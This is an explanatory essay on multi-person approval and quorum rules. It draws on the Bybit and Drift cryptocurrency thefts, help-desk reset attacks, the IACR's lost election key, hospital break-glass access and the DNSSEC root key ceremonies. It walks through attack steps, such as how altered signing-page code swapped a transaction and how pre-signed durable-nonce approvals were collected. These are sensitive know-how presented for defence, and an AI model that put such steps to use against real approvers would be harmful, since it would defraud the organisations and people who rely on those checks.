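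As a temporary measure during periods of high risk, Mandiant also recommends a live video call in which the employee holds an identity document next to their face. This is better than security questions, but it is getting weaker. In September 2026 Whittaker reported a breach of more than 150 million American and Canadian driver's licence photos, and a help desk agent on a video call can't handle the card to check whether it is forged. An in-person reset is harder to fake and exposes the impostor to arrest. It is too slow to use for every forgotten password, but most organisations have few enough approvers to use it for them.

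### Two hardware keys and one help desk

An approval rule is no stronger than the account recovery process behind it, because an attacker will use whichever route is easier. Suppose a company requires two approvers, who each log in with a hardware key, to release a valuable file. An attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing each key and its PIN, so the chance of stealing both is one in a million. But both approvers use the same help desk, which will register a new key for anyone with a convincing story, and an impostor succeeds 1 time in 10.

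| Route to two approvals | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Steal both hardware keys | 0.0001% |
| Two help desk calls, with unrelated outcomes | 1% |
| Two help desk calls, where a story that works once works again | 10% |

The inputs are invented, but better hardware keys would make almost no difference here. The help desk is a common-cause failure because any gap in its script will still be there on the next call. Clorox alleges that one help desk complied over several calls, which suggests that the bottom row may be realistic.

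A dishonest approver needs only one reset, since they can already give one of the approvals themselves. They probably also know the other approver's manager, employee number and holiday dates, and can call the help desk when that person is on a plane.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to restrict and monitor account resets and to require extra verification and approval for them. For approvers, that should mean that the ordinary help desk can't reset their accounts. Two people from a separate team could do it in person instead. If each approver also registers a spare key in advance and keeps it in a safe, losing one key won't require a reset.

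The approval system can block a newly registered key from approving anything for three days, while still allowing it to be used to log in. During that time it should notify the other approvers and the account's owner, using the owner's old contact details. Co-op's attackers began misusing the account within about an hour, so even a one-day delay would have given the real employee a chance to object first. It would also make sense to reject any request where both approvals come from recently reset accounts. The drawback is that an approver who loses both keys while travelling can't approve anything for days, so the company needs enough other approvers to manage without them.

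## What if approvers cannot see what they are approving?

An honest approver with a secure account and plenty of time can still approve a theft if the screen describes one action and the system carries out another. Cryptocurrency thefts are the clearest public record of this. Many companies keep their reserves in a multisig, an account that moves funds only with signatures from a quorum of keys. The signers are usually separate people with separate keys, the blockchain records exactly what they signed, and anyone can add up the losses.

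### The altered web page at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The money was in a cold wallet, a reserve whose keys stay offline. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that moving it required approval from three of six signers.

Bybit managed the wallet through a website run by another company, Safe. One signer proposed a transfer, and the others saw it on the same site and added their signatures. According to Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, the attackers infected a Safe developer's Mac on 4 February, when the developer ran a malicious program. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) describes how they then hijacked the developer's cloud sessions, which let them skip the second login factor. Investigators from the security firm Sygnia found that someone had planted malicious code in the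 cloud storage behind Safe's website (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*).

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain what the code did. For other customers the site worked normally. When a Bybit signer was about to approve a transfer from the cold wallet, the code

1. saved a copy of the transfer,
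2. replaced it with a different transaction,
3. sent the replacement to the signer's wallet for signature, and
4. attached that signature to the saved copy, so that the site still showed the original transfer.

The next signer therefore saw an ordinary transfer too.

The replacement transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet itself. Bybit's wallet was a small program on the Ethereum blockchain. It stored the address of a second program, which contained the wallet's rules, including the need for three signatures. The transaction ran a function that the attackers had written and named "transfer", like the standard function for moving tokens. Instead of moving tokens, the function overwrote the stored address, so the wallet now took its rules from the attackers' program. The function could do this because Safe's wallets allow an operation called *delegatecall*, which runs outside code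 as if it were the wallet's own.

As in the Ronin theft, the signatures were valid. The attackers emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes. The malicious code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the theft.

The signers had one more chance to notice, on their hardware wallets, which are small devices that hold a key and sign without revealing it. Some models have a screen. Rivas and colleagues could only infer what Bybit's signers saw, and did not establish which models they used. A Trezor Model T shows the transaction as a list of raw values. The most telling difference was that the "operation" field had changed from 0 to 1. On devices that can't show these fields, the owner has to sign without seeing them.

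Even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type on 14 January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and did not check carefully. That is probably true, but the devices showed the signers very little that a person could check.

Bybit said that two outside firms found no sign that its own systems had been compromised. If they were right, the rule failed even though the signers were honest and the company's computers were clean.

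### Signatures collected in advance at Drift

Drift, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. A five-member Security Council controlled its settings, and any two members could approve a change.

A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, according to Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit*. A transaction that uses a durable nonce, which is a stored number, stays valid until someone changes the number. This is useful for people who sign on offline computers, but a signer who has second thoughts can't withdraw the signature unless whoever controls the nonce changes it.

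BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the attack from blockchain records and Drift's own timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The attacker creates a token called CVT, then trades it over the following weeks to fake a price near $1 |
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two of them linked to council members, at least two of whom have signed |
| 27 March | Drift moves to a new council account after a change of member, which voids the earlier signatures |
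| 30 March | A nonce account linked to a member of the new council appears, and the attacker has two approvals again |
| 1 April | The attacker submits the signed transactions about a minute after Drift makes a routine test withdrawal |

The two transactions made the attacker Drift's administrator. The attacker then had the platform accept CVT as collateral, inflated its price with a false price feed, relaxed the withdrawal limits, and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

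The new council account had no time lock, so nothing delayed the change of administrator. Range says the move on 27 March had removed an earlier delay, typically of 24 to 72 hours. BlockSec confirms there was no delay on the day of the attack but doesn't mention an earlier one.

How the attacker got the signatures remains disputed. BlockSec suspects phishing or misleading requests, and notes that council members may approve administrative requests more readily during a handover because they expect them. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* interprets the attacker's quick recovery after 27 March as a sign that the attacker had deeply penetrated Drift's systems. In April, ForkLog reported that Drift suspected three routes: a code repository that a team member had copied, a fake wallet app, and a flaw that ran hidden code when somebody opened a file in an editor.

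Drift gave a fuller account in June, after an investigation by Mandiant. *Drift Attributes $280mn Exploit to North Korean Hackers, Outlines Security Overhaul* reports that Mandiant blamed a North Korean group. The attacker had used social engineering to get the approvals and had not stolen the secret phrases behind the members' keys. It is still unclear what the members saw when they signed. Clearer wording might have stopped them from signing if the request was accurate but confusing and came with a false explanation. But if malware had changed what their screens showed, they would have needed a second device to check the request.

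### Adding signers who use the same screen

When every signer relies on one web page, the number of signers hardly matters. The attackers who altered Safe's page needed no more code to get three signatures than to get one, and the same code could probably have got all six. Drift is weaker evidence for this, since the attacker may have deceived the two members separately.

Automated signers can have the same weakness. Exchanges pay customers from hot wallets, which are connected to the internet and don't need a human to approve each payment. At Binance, attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the signing service (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Donnelly (2026) writes in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote. Binance found no evidence that any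 keys had leaked.

In response to the Bybit theft, Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) propose a stricter condition in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*. Every group of signers large enough to release funds must include at least one that verifies the transaction independently. Few quorums would meet this condition. If one of Bybit's six signers had always checked transactions on separate equipment, and any three signers were equally likely to take part, that person would have been absent half the time.

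Four of the six must check independently to guarantee that every group of three includes a checker. With fewer, three who don't check could sign together. In general, an m-of-n quorum needs n − m + 1 independent checkers, which for Drift's 2-of-5 council would have meant four of the five members. Making one checker's signature compulsory takes less work, but then nothing can go ahead when that person is ill.

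### Which measures would have helped?

| Measure | Bybit | Drift | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable request on a separate screen | Probably | Probably, if the members read it | Less flexible wallets, or constant work on the translation |
| Recomputation on a second device | Yes, if the signers compared carefully | Only if malware had altered the request | Several minutes per signature and a spare machine |
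| Short expiry | No | Would have made the attack harder | Signers must be free at about the same time |
| Time lock, watched through separate software | Probably | Probably | Slow transfers and repairs |

*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), a study of readable signing, says that wallets are hard to read because engineers designed signing for computers to verify rather than for people to interpret. Users may see a token symbol, an address or an amount without learning what their signature will do. Ethereum has a standard for labelling the fields of a message, but the labels can't show what an instruction nested inside another one does. The Bybit attackers nested their instruction in this way.

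Translating that instruction into English might have made things worse, because a simple translator would have found a function named "transfer" and reported a transfer of zero tokens. A useful screen would have to show the effect, such as "this replaces the rules of your wallet". Software can find the effect by running the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and listing what changes, but someone has to keep that software up to date and secure.

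Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, so the screen needs to show only an amount and a destination. This would have suited Bybit's reserve, which mostly sent ether to another of the company's wallets. It is a much worse fit for Drift's council, which had to change many kinds of settings.

### Checking on a second device

A clear description is useless if an attacker controls the screen that displays it. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) argues for a hardware wallet with its own display. An attacker who has taken over the user's computer can make a software wallet and the website show the same false details. With a separate display, the user can compare the details on the wallet with those on the website.

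When the display isn't readable, a signer can compare *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint of the transaction, here 64 characters long, that changes completely if any detail changes. The signer enters the intended transfer into a program on a second computer and compares the resulting hash with the one on the hardware wallet. At Bybit, the two would have differed. Both the program and the details of the intended transfer have to come from somewhere other than the suspect website. The details could come from a written instruction from the finance department, for example.

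This takes several minutes, and people will look for shortcuts. Suppose signers compare only the first four and last four characters. An attacker can keep making small changes to a malicious transaction until those eight characters match. This takes about 4 billion attempts on average, which a modern computer can easily do.

Computers are better at this kind of comparison. Safe's server accepted signatures that did not match the transfers attached to them, and after the theft Safe added a check that rejects mismatches. Bybit could also have run its own check, because signatures sent to Safe are public. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that tests transactions against set policies. Such a service might have raised an alarm after the first bad signature, before the third signer approved. It could have blocked the transaction only if it held a required key, because the attackers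 sent the signed transaction to the blockchain themselves.

A second device doesn't help someone who has been misled about a genuine request. If a caller persuades a council member that a change of administrator is part of a planned handover, the hashes will still match.

### Approvals that expire and cover one action

Under European payment rules, the code that authorises a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and must become invalid if either changes. This stops a clerk from editing a payment after approval, but it would not have protected Bybit or Drift, where each signature was already tied to one exact transaction, but the wrong one. Tying an approval to specific details protects the approver only if the approver has confirmed those details independently.

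Syed and colleagues designed a protocol that does this for customers' withdrawals. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, asset and network to a service that the withdrawal system doesn't control. Each confirmation expires and can be used only once. The signers then decode the proposed transaction themselves and compare it with the confirmation. If they can't tell what a transaction would do, they hold it. Changes to the wallet's rules need separate approval, even when they move no money.

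In tests, a simplified version rejected 1,200 bad requests and accepted 3,000 good ones. When the researchers compromised the confirmation service, malicious requests got through, but a separate spending limit still capped the losses. The tests used synthetic records and did not decode real blockchain transactions, so they show that the logic works but not how well it would handle a disguised "transfer" like Bybit's.

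*Expiry* limits the delay between signing and execution. Without durable nonces, Drift's attacker would have had to get and use both signatures within about 90 seconds. That is much harder than collecting them over several days, though perhaps still possible for someone who controls both signers' computers. The change of council account on 27 March voided the old signatures, much as an expiry date would have, but the attacker replaced them within three days.

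A short expiry limit requires signers to be available at nearly the same time. Ninety seconds is impractical for signers in different time zones or those who carry signatures by hand from an offline computer. A limit of a few hours would suit most of them and would still have voided everything Drift's attacker had collected by 30 March. Bybit's attackers immediately used the signatures they obtained, so expiry would not have hindered them.

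### Time locks

A time lock works no matter how the attacker deceived the signers, so it is especially useful when the method is uncertain. If Drift had enforced a 24-hour delay, the change of administrator would have been visible on the blockchain for a day before it took effect.

As with a coerced transfer, a delay helps only if somebody notices the pending change and cancels it. A Bybit employee who checked a pending transaction on Safe's website might have seen only the original transfer, however long the delay, so the person watching needs to read the blockchain through different software. It also makes sense to let one person cancel what two or three have approved, because a mistaken cancellation usually wastes only time. But an attacker who gains the power to cancel can block every repair.

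Delays can be harmful in an emergency, such as when thieves are exploiting a flaw and a platform may need to act within minutes. A common compromise is to let a small group pause the system immediately but delay anything that moves money or grants new powers. Syed and colleagues warn that a pause function must not become a way to transfer funds without limits.

Customers who withdraw money from an exchange won't wait a day either. For those payments, a spending limit can replace a time lock by capping what a thief can take before someone intervenes. The limit's period matters as much as its amount, because a limit of $10 million an hour allows losses of $240 million a day if nobody notices.

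The time lock also needs protection. If Range is right, Drift lost its delay through a planned change that the council was authorized to make. Any request to shorten a delay should have to wait out the existing one, and so should any move of control to a new account with different settings.

### A job labelled "debugging"

The same gap exists wherever an approver reads a description and a computer runs something else. Suppose an engineer asks to run a job on a company's servers, giving the reason as "debugging". A colleague sees only the engineer's name, the job's title and the reason, and approves it. The job runs a script that copies a folder of confidential files to an outside address. The engineer may have written the script to steal the files, or an intruder may have changed it without the engineer knowing.

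Even if the colleague reads the script, they may not see all the code that will run. The script may start a second script, much as Bybit's replacement transaction ran code stored elsewhere. It may also load "the latest version" of some program, which anyone with access to that program can change after the approval. To prevent this, the system can record a hash of the code, everything it loads and its settings, and refuse to run anything that doesn't match. The approval can also be limited to a single run and expire at the end of the day.

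That locks in what will run, but the colleague may still have approved the wrong thing. The approval screen should therefore show what the job will be able to do, taken from the permission system rather than from the engineer's description. Someone with no programming skill can question a line such as "can read 40,000 customer files and send data outside the company". The servers should then enforce what the screen shows. If the colleague approves a job to read error logs, the job should not be able to open the confidential folder, whatever its script contains. The servers could also cap how much data the job can send out.

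The engineer should not administer the system that produces this screen. Otherwise a dishonest engineer could alter what the colleague sees, as the attackers did with Safe's website.

Engineers who are debugging often don't know in advance which commands they will need. If they had to get approval for each one, their colleagues would soon approve them all without reading them, as most of the Claude Code testers did. It is more practical to approve a session in which the engineer can run any command on a fixed set of files, with no connection to the outside. Copying anything out of the session would need its own approval, and the approver would see the actual files and where they were going.

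## What happens when a key holder is missing?

An approver who can stop a bad request can also delay a good one by falling ill, boarding a plane or losing a key. Requiring more approvers makes a rule harder to abuse but also makes such delays more likely. People complain when a payment or repair is held up, but nobody notices the thefts that a strict rule prevents, which are most of the rule's benefit. Organisations that suffer delays therefore tend to lower the quorum, or to keep the official quorum and work around it, as staff at Punjab National Bank did when they shared passwords on busy mornings.

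### The quorum formula

Suppose each of n key holders is available with probability p, and one holder's absence doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that at least m of them are available is

Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1 – p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n.

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly k holders are available. The same formula gives the risk of abuse if p is the chance that an attacker can subvert a given holder.

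If each holder is available 95% of the time, a three-of-three rule can be met 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time. A two-of-three rule can also be met when exactly one holder is missing, which adds 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 and brings the total to 99.3%. The table also shows the risk if an attacker has a 5% chance of subverting each holder.

| Quorum | Enough holders available | Enough holders subverted |
|---|---|---|
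| 3-of-3 | 85.7% | 0.0125% |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 0.725% |
| 3-of-4 | 98.6% | 0.048% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.9% | 0.116% |
| 4-of-6 | 99.8% | 0.009% |

Moving from three-of-three to two-of-three approval makes blocked requests about 20 times rarer and successful attacks 58 times more likely. The lower quorum can still be worthwhile because any honest request can be delayed, while very few requests come from an attacker. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker and a delay costs $1,000, the lower quorum is worthwhile if a successful attack would cost less than about $19 million. It makes sense for most company payments, but much less for a cryptocurrency reserve like Bybit's.

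These figures are correct only if key holders are absent independently of one another, and real absences cluster. Key holders go to the same conferences and catch the same flu, and in 2020 the pandemic kept holders of the internet's root key away from ceremony 41. A 1% chance of an event that keeps every holder away would cut the availability of a two-of-three rule from 99.3% to 98.3%, and adding more holders would not make up that loss.

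### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society whose members include many of the people who invent such schemes, lost the results of its 2025 election because of a three-of-three rule. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that members voted for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November. They used Helios, an open-source online voting system.

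Helios encrypts each ballot before posting it to a public board. It can count the ballots without opening them, because multiplying the encrypted votes together produces an encrypted total, and only that total needs decrypting (Keeler and Smyth, 2026, *Secrecy and Verifiability*). But anyone who can decrypt the total can also decrypt a single ballot, so the IACR divided this power among three trustees, each with a private key, and all three had to take part in decryption.

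Eight days before voting opened in the IACR's election, the board's minutes recorded that preparations were "proceeding as planned" (IACR, 2025). When voting closed, two of the three trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key. Without his part, nobody could recover the result. The election's public page showed whose part was missing.

The IACR cancelled the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. This time any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, and there were written procedures for looking after their keys. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association's president, Michel Abdalla, replaced him. The IACR board page now lists a president with a term from 2026 to 2028, so the second vote evidently produced a result.

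There is a good case for the change. Under three-of-three, each trustee is a single point of failure and has a veto. A trustee who expected to dislike the result could force a new election by claiming to have lost a key. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2025, and the IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Trustees also lose keys fairly often. The IACR had used Helios every year since 2010, according to Keeler and Smyth. If each election had three trustees, they lost one key out of 48. At that rate, a three-of-three election would fail about once in 16 years and a two-of-three election about once in 780. One lost key is too little data for a reliable estimate, but two-of-three would fail far less often at any plausible rate of loss.

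The argument against the change is that any two trustees can now together read how every member voted, which the IACR had said its old rule prevented. A reader made this point in the comments on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), and another proposed requiring three of five trustees instead. heise online's *WTF* described the change as a slight weakening.

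Two dishonest trustees still couldn't announce a false count, because Helios publishes a proof that anyone can check. But they could read the votes without anyone ever knowing, whereas a lost key was obvious at once and delayed the association by about five weeks. For an election that can be repeated, the old rule was less foolish than it looked afterwards. Requiring three of five trustees would have been better than either rule, though it would have meant finding two more volunteers. Keeler and Smyth use three-of-five as their example of a scheme in which two corrupt trustees can't decrypt anything, and it would also have survived the loss of two keys.

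### Weakening a rule without changing it

The IACR announced its lower quorum, so its members could argue about it. Other organisations end up with a weaker rule that nobody chose.

*Spare keys* are a sensible precaution if they are kept in separate places. Suppose three holders each put a backup in the office safe because it is the most secure place they have. Anyone who opens the safe then has all three keys. If a thief has a 1% chance of opening it, the risk of all three keys being stolen is at least 1%, or 80 times the 0.0125% in the table, even though the rule still requires three keys.

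Standing delegations usually begin as a favour during a busy period and stay in place after it ends, like the permission that supplied the fifth signature in the Ronin theft. Routine maintenance can also remove settings, as apparently happened with Drift's time lock.

*Deputies* are harder to object to, since every holder needs holidays. But organisations often vet the holders carefully and then let each of them name a deputy informally. Suppose each of three holders has a deputy who can act instead, and deputies are available as often as holders but three times as easy to subvert. An attacker then has a 19% chance of subverting the holder or the deputy in any one pair, and a 0.71% chance of doing so in all three pairs. The chance that all three approvals are available rises to 99.3%. A two-of-three rule without deputies gives almost the same chances of subversion and availability, so the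 organisation has in effect lowered its quorum, although its written policy is still three-of-three.

Vetting the deputies as thoroughly as the holders would reduce the risk to about 0.09%. That is still seven times the original risk, but it is a much smaller increase for the same availability.

### When emergency access becomes routine

Auditors have measured break-glass access, an emergency route around the normal rule, better than other forms of weakening. Most of the data comes from healthcare, where the normal rule usually limits what one person can see rather than requiring a second person's approval, but the pressure to get around it is similar. Hospitals give staff access according to their roles, and *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* explains that hospitals have to allow exceptions because care comes first in an emergency.

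Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions and found them "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves to open records, and had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way. The roles probably didn't match the work, so staff had to declare an exception to do an ordinary job; so many people can't all have been snooping. But a snooper's access would be almost impossible to pick out among so many others.

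Australia's national health record system has a narrower emergency function, which lets a clinician override the access code a patient has put on their record if there is a serious threat to somebody's health or safety. PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk* quotes the national auditor's finding that monthly use of the function rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that only 8.2% of uses were as intended.

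PortSwigger went too far in taking this as evidence of widespread misuse. According to *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019), the 8.2% is the share of emergency accesses that involved a record with access controls. The other records had no controls to override, so staff had mostly used emergency access on records they could have opened without it. The number of records also grew greatly in that period because the system became opt-out.

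After each emergency access, the agency in charge wrote to the healthcare provider to ask for an explanation. Some providers never answered. Others gave answers that suggested a breach of the law, but neither they nor the agency reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) concluded that the agency couldn't be sure that all the emergency accesses were proper.

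The regulator later surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that, according to the central logs, had used the function in 2022. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* reports that 65% of respondents said they hadn't used it. Only 28% kept a record of each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 that had a written policy on keeping such records, almost half did not keep them.

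More than 63% gave no reason that matched the emergencies the function was built for, though only 5% gave no lawful reason. The most common alternative was that the patient had consented, and some staff had used the function to open their own records. Since most respondents didn't know that anyone had used it, many of these reasons must be guesses. The OAIC's guidance, *My Health Record emergency access function*, says the need for emergency access should be rare and misuse can bring civil or criminal penalties, but penalties are a weak deterrent when so few organisations check the logs.

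A strict quorum can make emergency "break-glass" access routine. If a company with a three-of-three rule used emergency access whenever a key holder was missing, it would use it for one request in seven. A thief could wait for a day when a holder was away. Under a two-of-three rule, the company would need emergency access for about one request in 138, and each use would stand out. The best argument for a lower quorum is probably that people may actually follow it.

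Emergency access is safer if somebody with a reason to care hears about it immediately. *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)*, a help page from the British patient-record service Patients Know Best, describes a system in which the clinician's access ends at logout, a registered patient gets an email, and the organisation's privacy officer receives a report of every use. A company could similarly notify all its key holders, including the absent one, and have two uninvolved people review each use the next day. It should also count the uses, because a continuing rise probably means that the normal rule doesn't fit the work, and reminding staff of the rule won't fix that.

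### Alternatives to a lower quorum

Adding holders while keeping the same ratio improves both columns of the table. Four-of-six requires two thirds of the holders, like two-of-three, but it is available slightly more often and its risk of abuse is about 84 times lower. It is also better than three-of-three on both measures. The risk stays below that of two-of-three even if the extra holders are somewhat less reliable. If an attacker had a 10% chance of subverting each of the six, the risk would be 0.13%, compared with 0.725% for two-of-three. However, six people need vetting and training, four of them have to find time for each request, and a small organisation may not have six independent people.

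*Regular proof of possession* detects a lost key while enough others remain to replace it. For example, each holder might sign a dated test message once a month, which shows that the key works without revealing it. Suppose each of five holders has a 1% chance of losing a key in any month, and approval requires three of the five keys. If nobody checks for two years, there is a 7% chance that at least three keys are lost and the asset is permanently inaccessible. With monthly checks and prompt replacement, the chance over the same two years is about 0.02%.

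The IACR could have asked its trustees to decrypt a dummy ballot before voting opened. That would have revealed the problem only if Yung had already lost his key, but a second test halfway through voting could have caught a later loss. Each test also adds risk, because it takes a key out of storage and gets its holder used to signing on request. The test message has to look nothing like a real transaction, and the holder needs a reliable way to tell the two apart.

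Holders can replace a lost share only while a quorum remains. In a three-of-five scheme, the four remaining holders can create new shares for five people. If they delay, the scheme is effectively three-of-four, and another loss makes it three-of-three, with availability down to 85.7%. They should also move the asset to a new key, or at least destroy their old shares, because somebody may find the lost one.

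Rehearsing recovery with a test key that protects nothing valuable shows whether the plan works before a real key has to be recovered. A written plan may depend on a safe whose combination only one person knows, or on software that no longer runs on the office computers. The recovery process also has to require as many people as the normal one.

Finally, an organisation can plan its work so that a delay does little harm. If all three holders are available 85.7% of the time, and the work can wait for up to three attempts, it gets done 99.7% of the time. This is more reliable than a single attempt under two-of-three, and it doesn't increase the risk of abuse. The attempts have to be far enough apart for a sick holder to recover, so a company that must renew a key by 30 June should schedule the first attempt for April. Waiting doesn't recover a lost key, so the holders still need to prove regularly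 that they have theirs.

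## What have the internet's key signing ceremonies shown?

Four times a year, a small group usually meets in a guarded building in California or Virginia to use the key at the top of the internet's naming system. The group follows a script in front of witnesses, a procedure cryptographers call a key ceremony. Normally at least three members come from outside the organisation that runs it. That organisation publishes its scripts, logs and camera footage, so the public record shows in unusual detail how a quorum copes with broken equipment, absent members and retirements, though it shows much less about how the quorum would cope with a capable thief.

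### What the root key signs

When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup starts from the root zone, a list of the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com or .nl. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS records so that computers can detect forged ones.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through an affiliate called PTI. The root key signs a second set of keys, which sign the list, as one of the outside key holders explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The American company Verisign holds the second set and uses it to sign everyday changes to the list. The root key leaves its safe only to sign Verisign's keys for the next few months.

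Somebody who stole the root key could approve a signing key of their own, then sign a false root zone that sent .com lookups to their own servers. They would also have to deliver the false answers, for instance by controlling the victims' internet provider. Many computers don't check DNSSEC signatures, but those that do would accept the forgery.

### Inside a ceremony

The two sites are in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each has two safes. One holds a laptop and several hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that store the root key and use it without revealing it. The other holds deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the HSMs. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four different roles to reach and use the key.

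| Step | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
| Open the two safes | One of two controllers for each safe |
| Activate an HSM | Three of the site's seven crypto officers |

The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet community. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), they can't be affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or PTI, which runs the IANA service. Each officer has a physical key to one deposit box, which opens only when the administrator uses a second key. The cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which appears in the published policy, so the protection comes from limiting who can reach the cards.

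Staff start the laptop from a DVD and connect the HSM, which the officers activate with their cards. Verisign's request comes on a USB stick. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the signing program checks the request, then displays each key's identifying number and the dates its signature will cover. In the 2022 example, each signature lasts three weeks and a new one starts every ten days. Staff carry out the signing while the officers check serial numbers, seals and tamper-evident bags against the script. The officers must stay while the HSM is active. An outside firm audits the process, and anyone can watch the video stream.

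PTI says it designed these combinations so that, if 5% of trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a full set of colluders would be below one in a million. That is correct if people are dishonest independently and no more than three people hold each of the administrator and witness roles. With four in each, the chance rises to about 1.2 in a million. The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because four of the seven participants are insiders and a senior manager could put pressure on all of them. If every insider cooperated, they would need only three of the seven officers to be dishonest, which has a chance of about 1 in 270.

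The officers also have less control than the quorum rule seems to give them. Their smart cards stay in the building, because IANA requires each site to store everything needed to activate its HSMs. Anyone who controlled a site for long enough could drill open the safes and boxes and would not need the officers. The sites rely on locks, cameras and seals to prevent this or reveal it afterwards.

For recovery, PTI keeps encrypted backups of the root key in the equipment safes, and seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts them. Any five can rebuild that key, but they also need PTI's staff to fetch the backups. Recovery should almost never be necessary, so a higher quorum is worth the extra delay. Each recovery holder must prove every year that they still have their share, a check that might have saved the cryptologists' election.

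### Ceremony 40 and the broken lock

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, technicians came to El Segundo to replace the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing them. The first replacement went well. On the second safe, the old lock accepted the combination but the bolt didn't move.

Kim Davies, then PTI's president, writes in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that in ten years of ceremonies, the operator had always kept the following day free as a backup and had never needed it. This time one day was not enough, and the repair could not start until Friday 14 February. A locksmith then had to drill through the lock. One of the crypto officers recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that the job was supposed to take a few hours. It took about 20 hours over two days, partly because drilling set off anti-burglary mechanisms.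 The ceremony started on Saturday afternoon, about three days late.

Officers travel from all over the world and usually stay only for the ceremony and its backup day. Three were able to stay longer, exactly the number needed. If one of them had needed to fly home, the operator would have had to bring officers back later or change its plans for the next ceremony. The officer who wrote the account finished just in time to catch a postponed flight to Melbourne.

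IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) named the Culpeper site as a fallback. Culpeper had all the equipment, but its deposit boxes belonged to seven other officers, so the three waiting in California couldn't have opened them. When a safe breaks at one site, the other site is a usable backup only if enough of its own officers can get there.

The delay did no harm because the ceremony was producing signatures for April to June, which left the operator about six weeks to spare. That margin protected the internet better than the attendance of exactly three officers did, and it also let the operator plan for the pandemic a few weeks later.

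### Ceremony 41 and the missing officers

The next ceremony, due on 23 April 2020, had to produce signatures for July onwards, but most of the officers couldn't travel. On 26 March, Davies told a mailing list for DNS operators that there were three options. The operator could hold the ceremony as planned, move the date and use only officers who lived in the United States, or follow its disaster plan and have staff run the ceremony alone. He was preparing for the last option, in which staff would get three officers' smart cards by borrowing their deposit box keys or drilling the boxes open.

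Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the cards without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Another participant, Warren, asked how anyone could prove that nothing bad happened after the ceremony, when the cameras were off and staff still had a "big pile-o-keys". Numbered seals could go over the locks, but the people with the keys would sign them. Kisteleki (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, agreed that nobody could prove that nothing bad had happened. He trusted the staff, but pointed out that the plan required trust.

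Davies answered that confidence should not depend only on the officers. In a message from the same discussion, quoted in Lansing (2020), he listed the other protections: outside auditors had approved the operation every year since 2010, and anyone could download the footage, software and logs. He also told Myasoedov that the officers would oversee the custody of their credentials remotely and could interrupt. Lansing thought the remaining problem was mostly perception, though he also wanted to avoid drilling.

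Four officers handed over their keys. ICANN gave them to different employees in the Los Angeles area, so no single employee received a quorum of keys. Seven people were in the building for the ceremony, and the officers took part by video.

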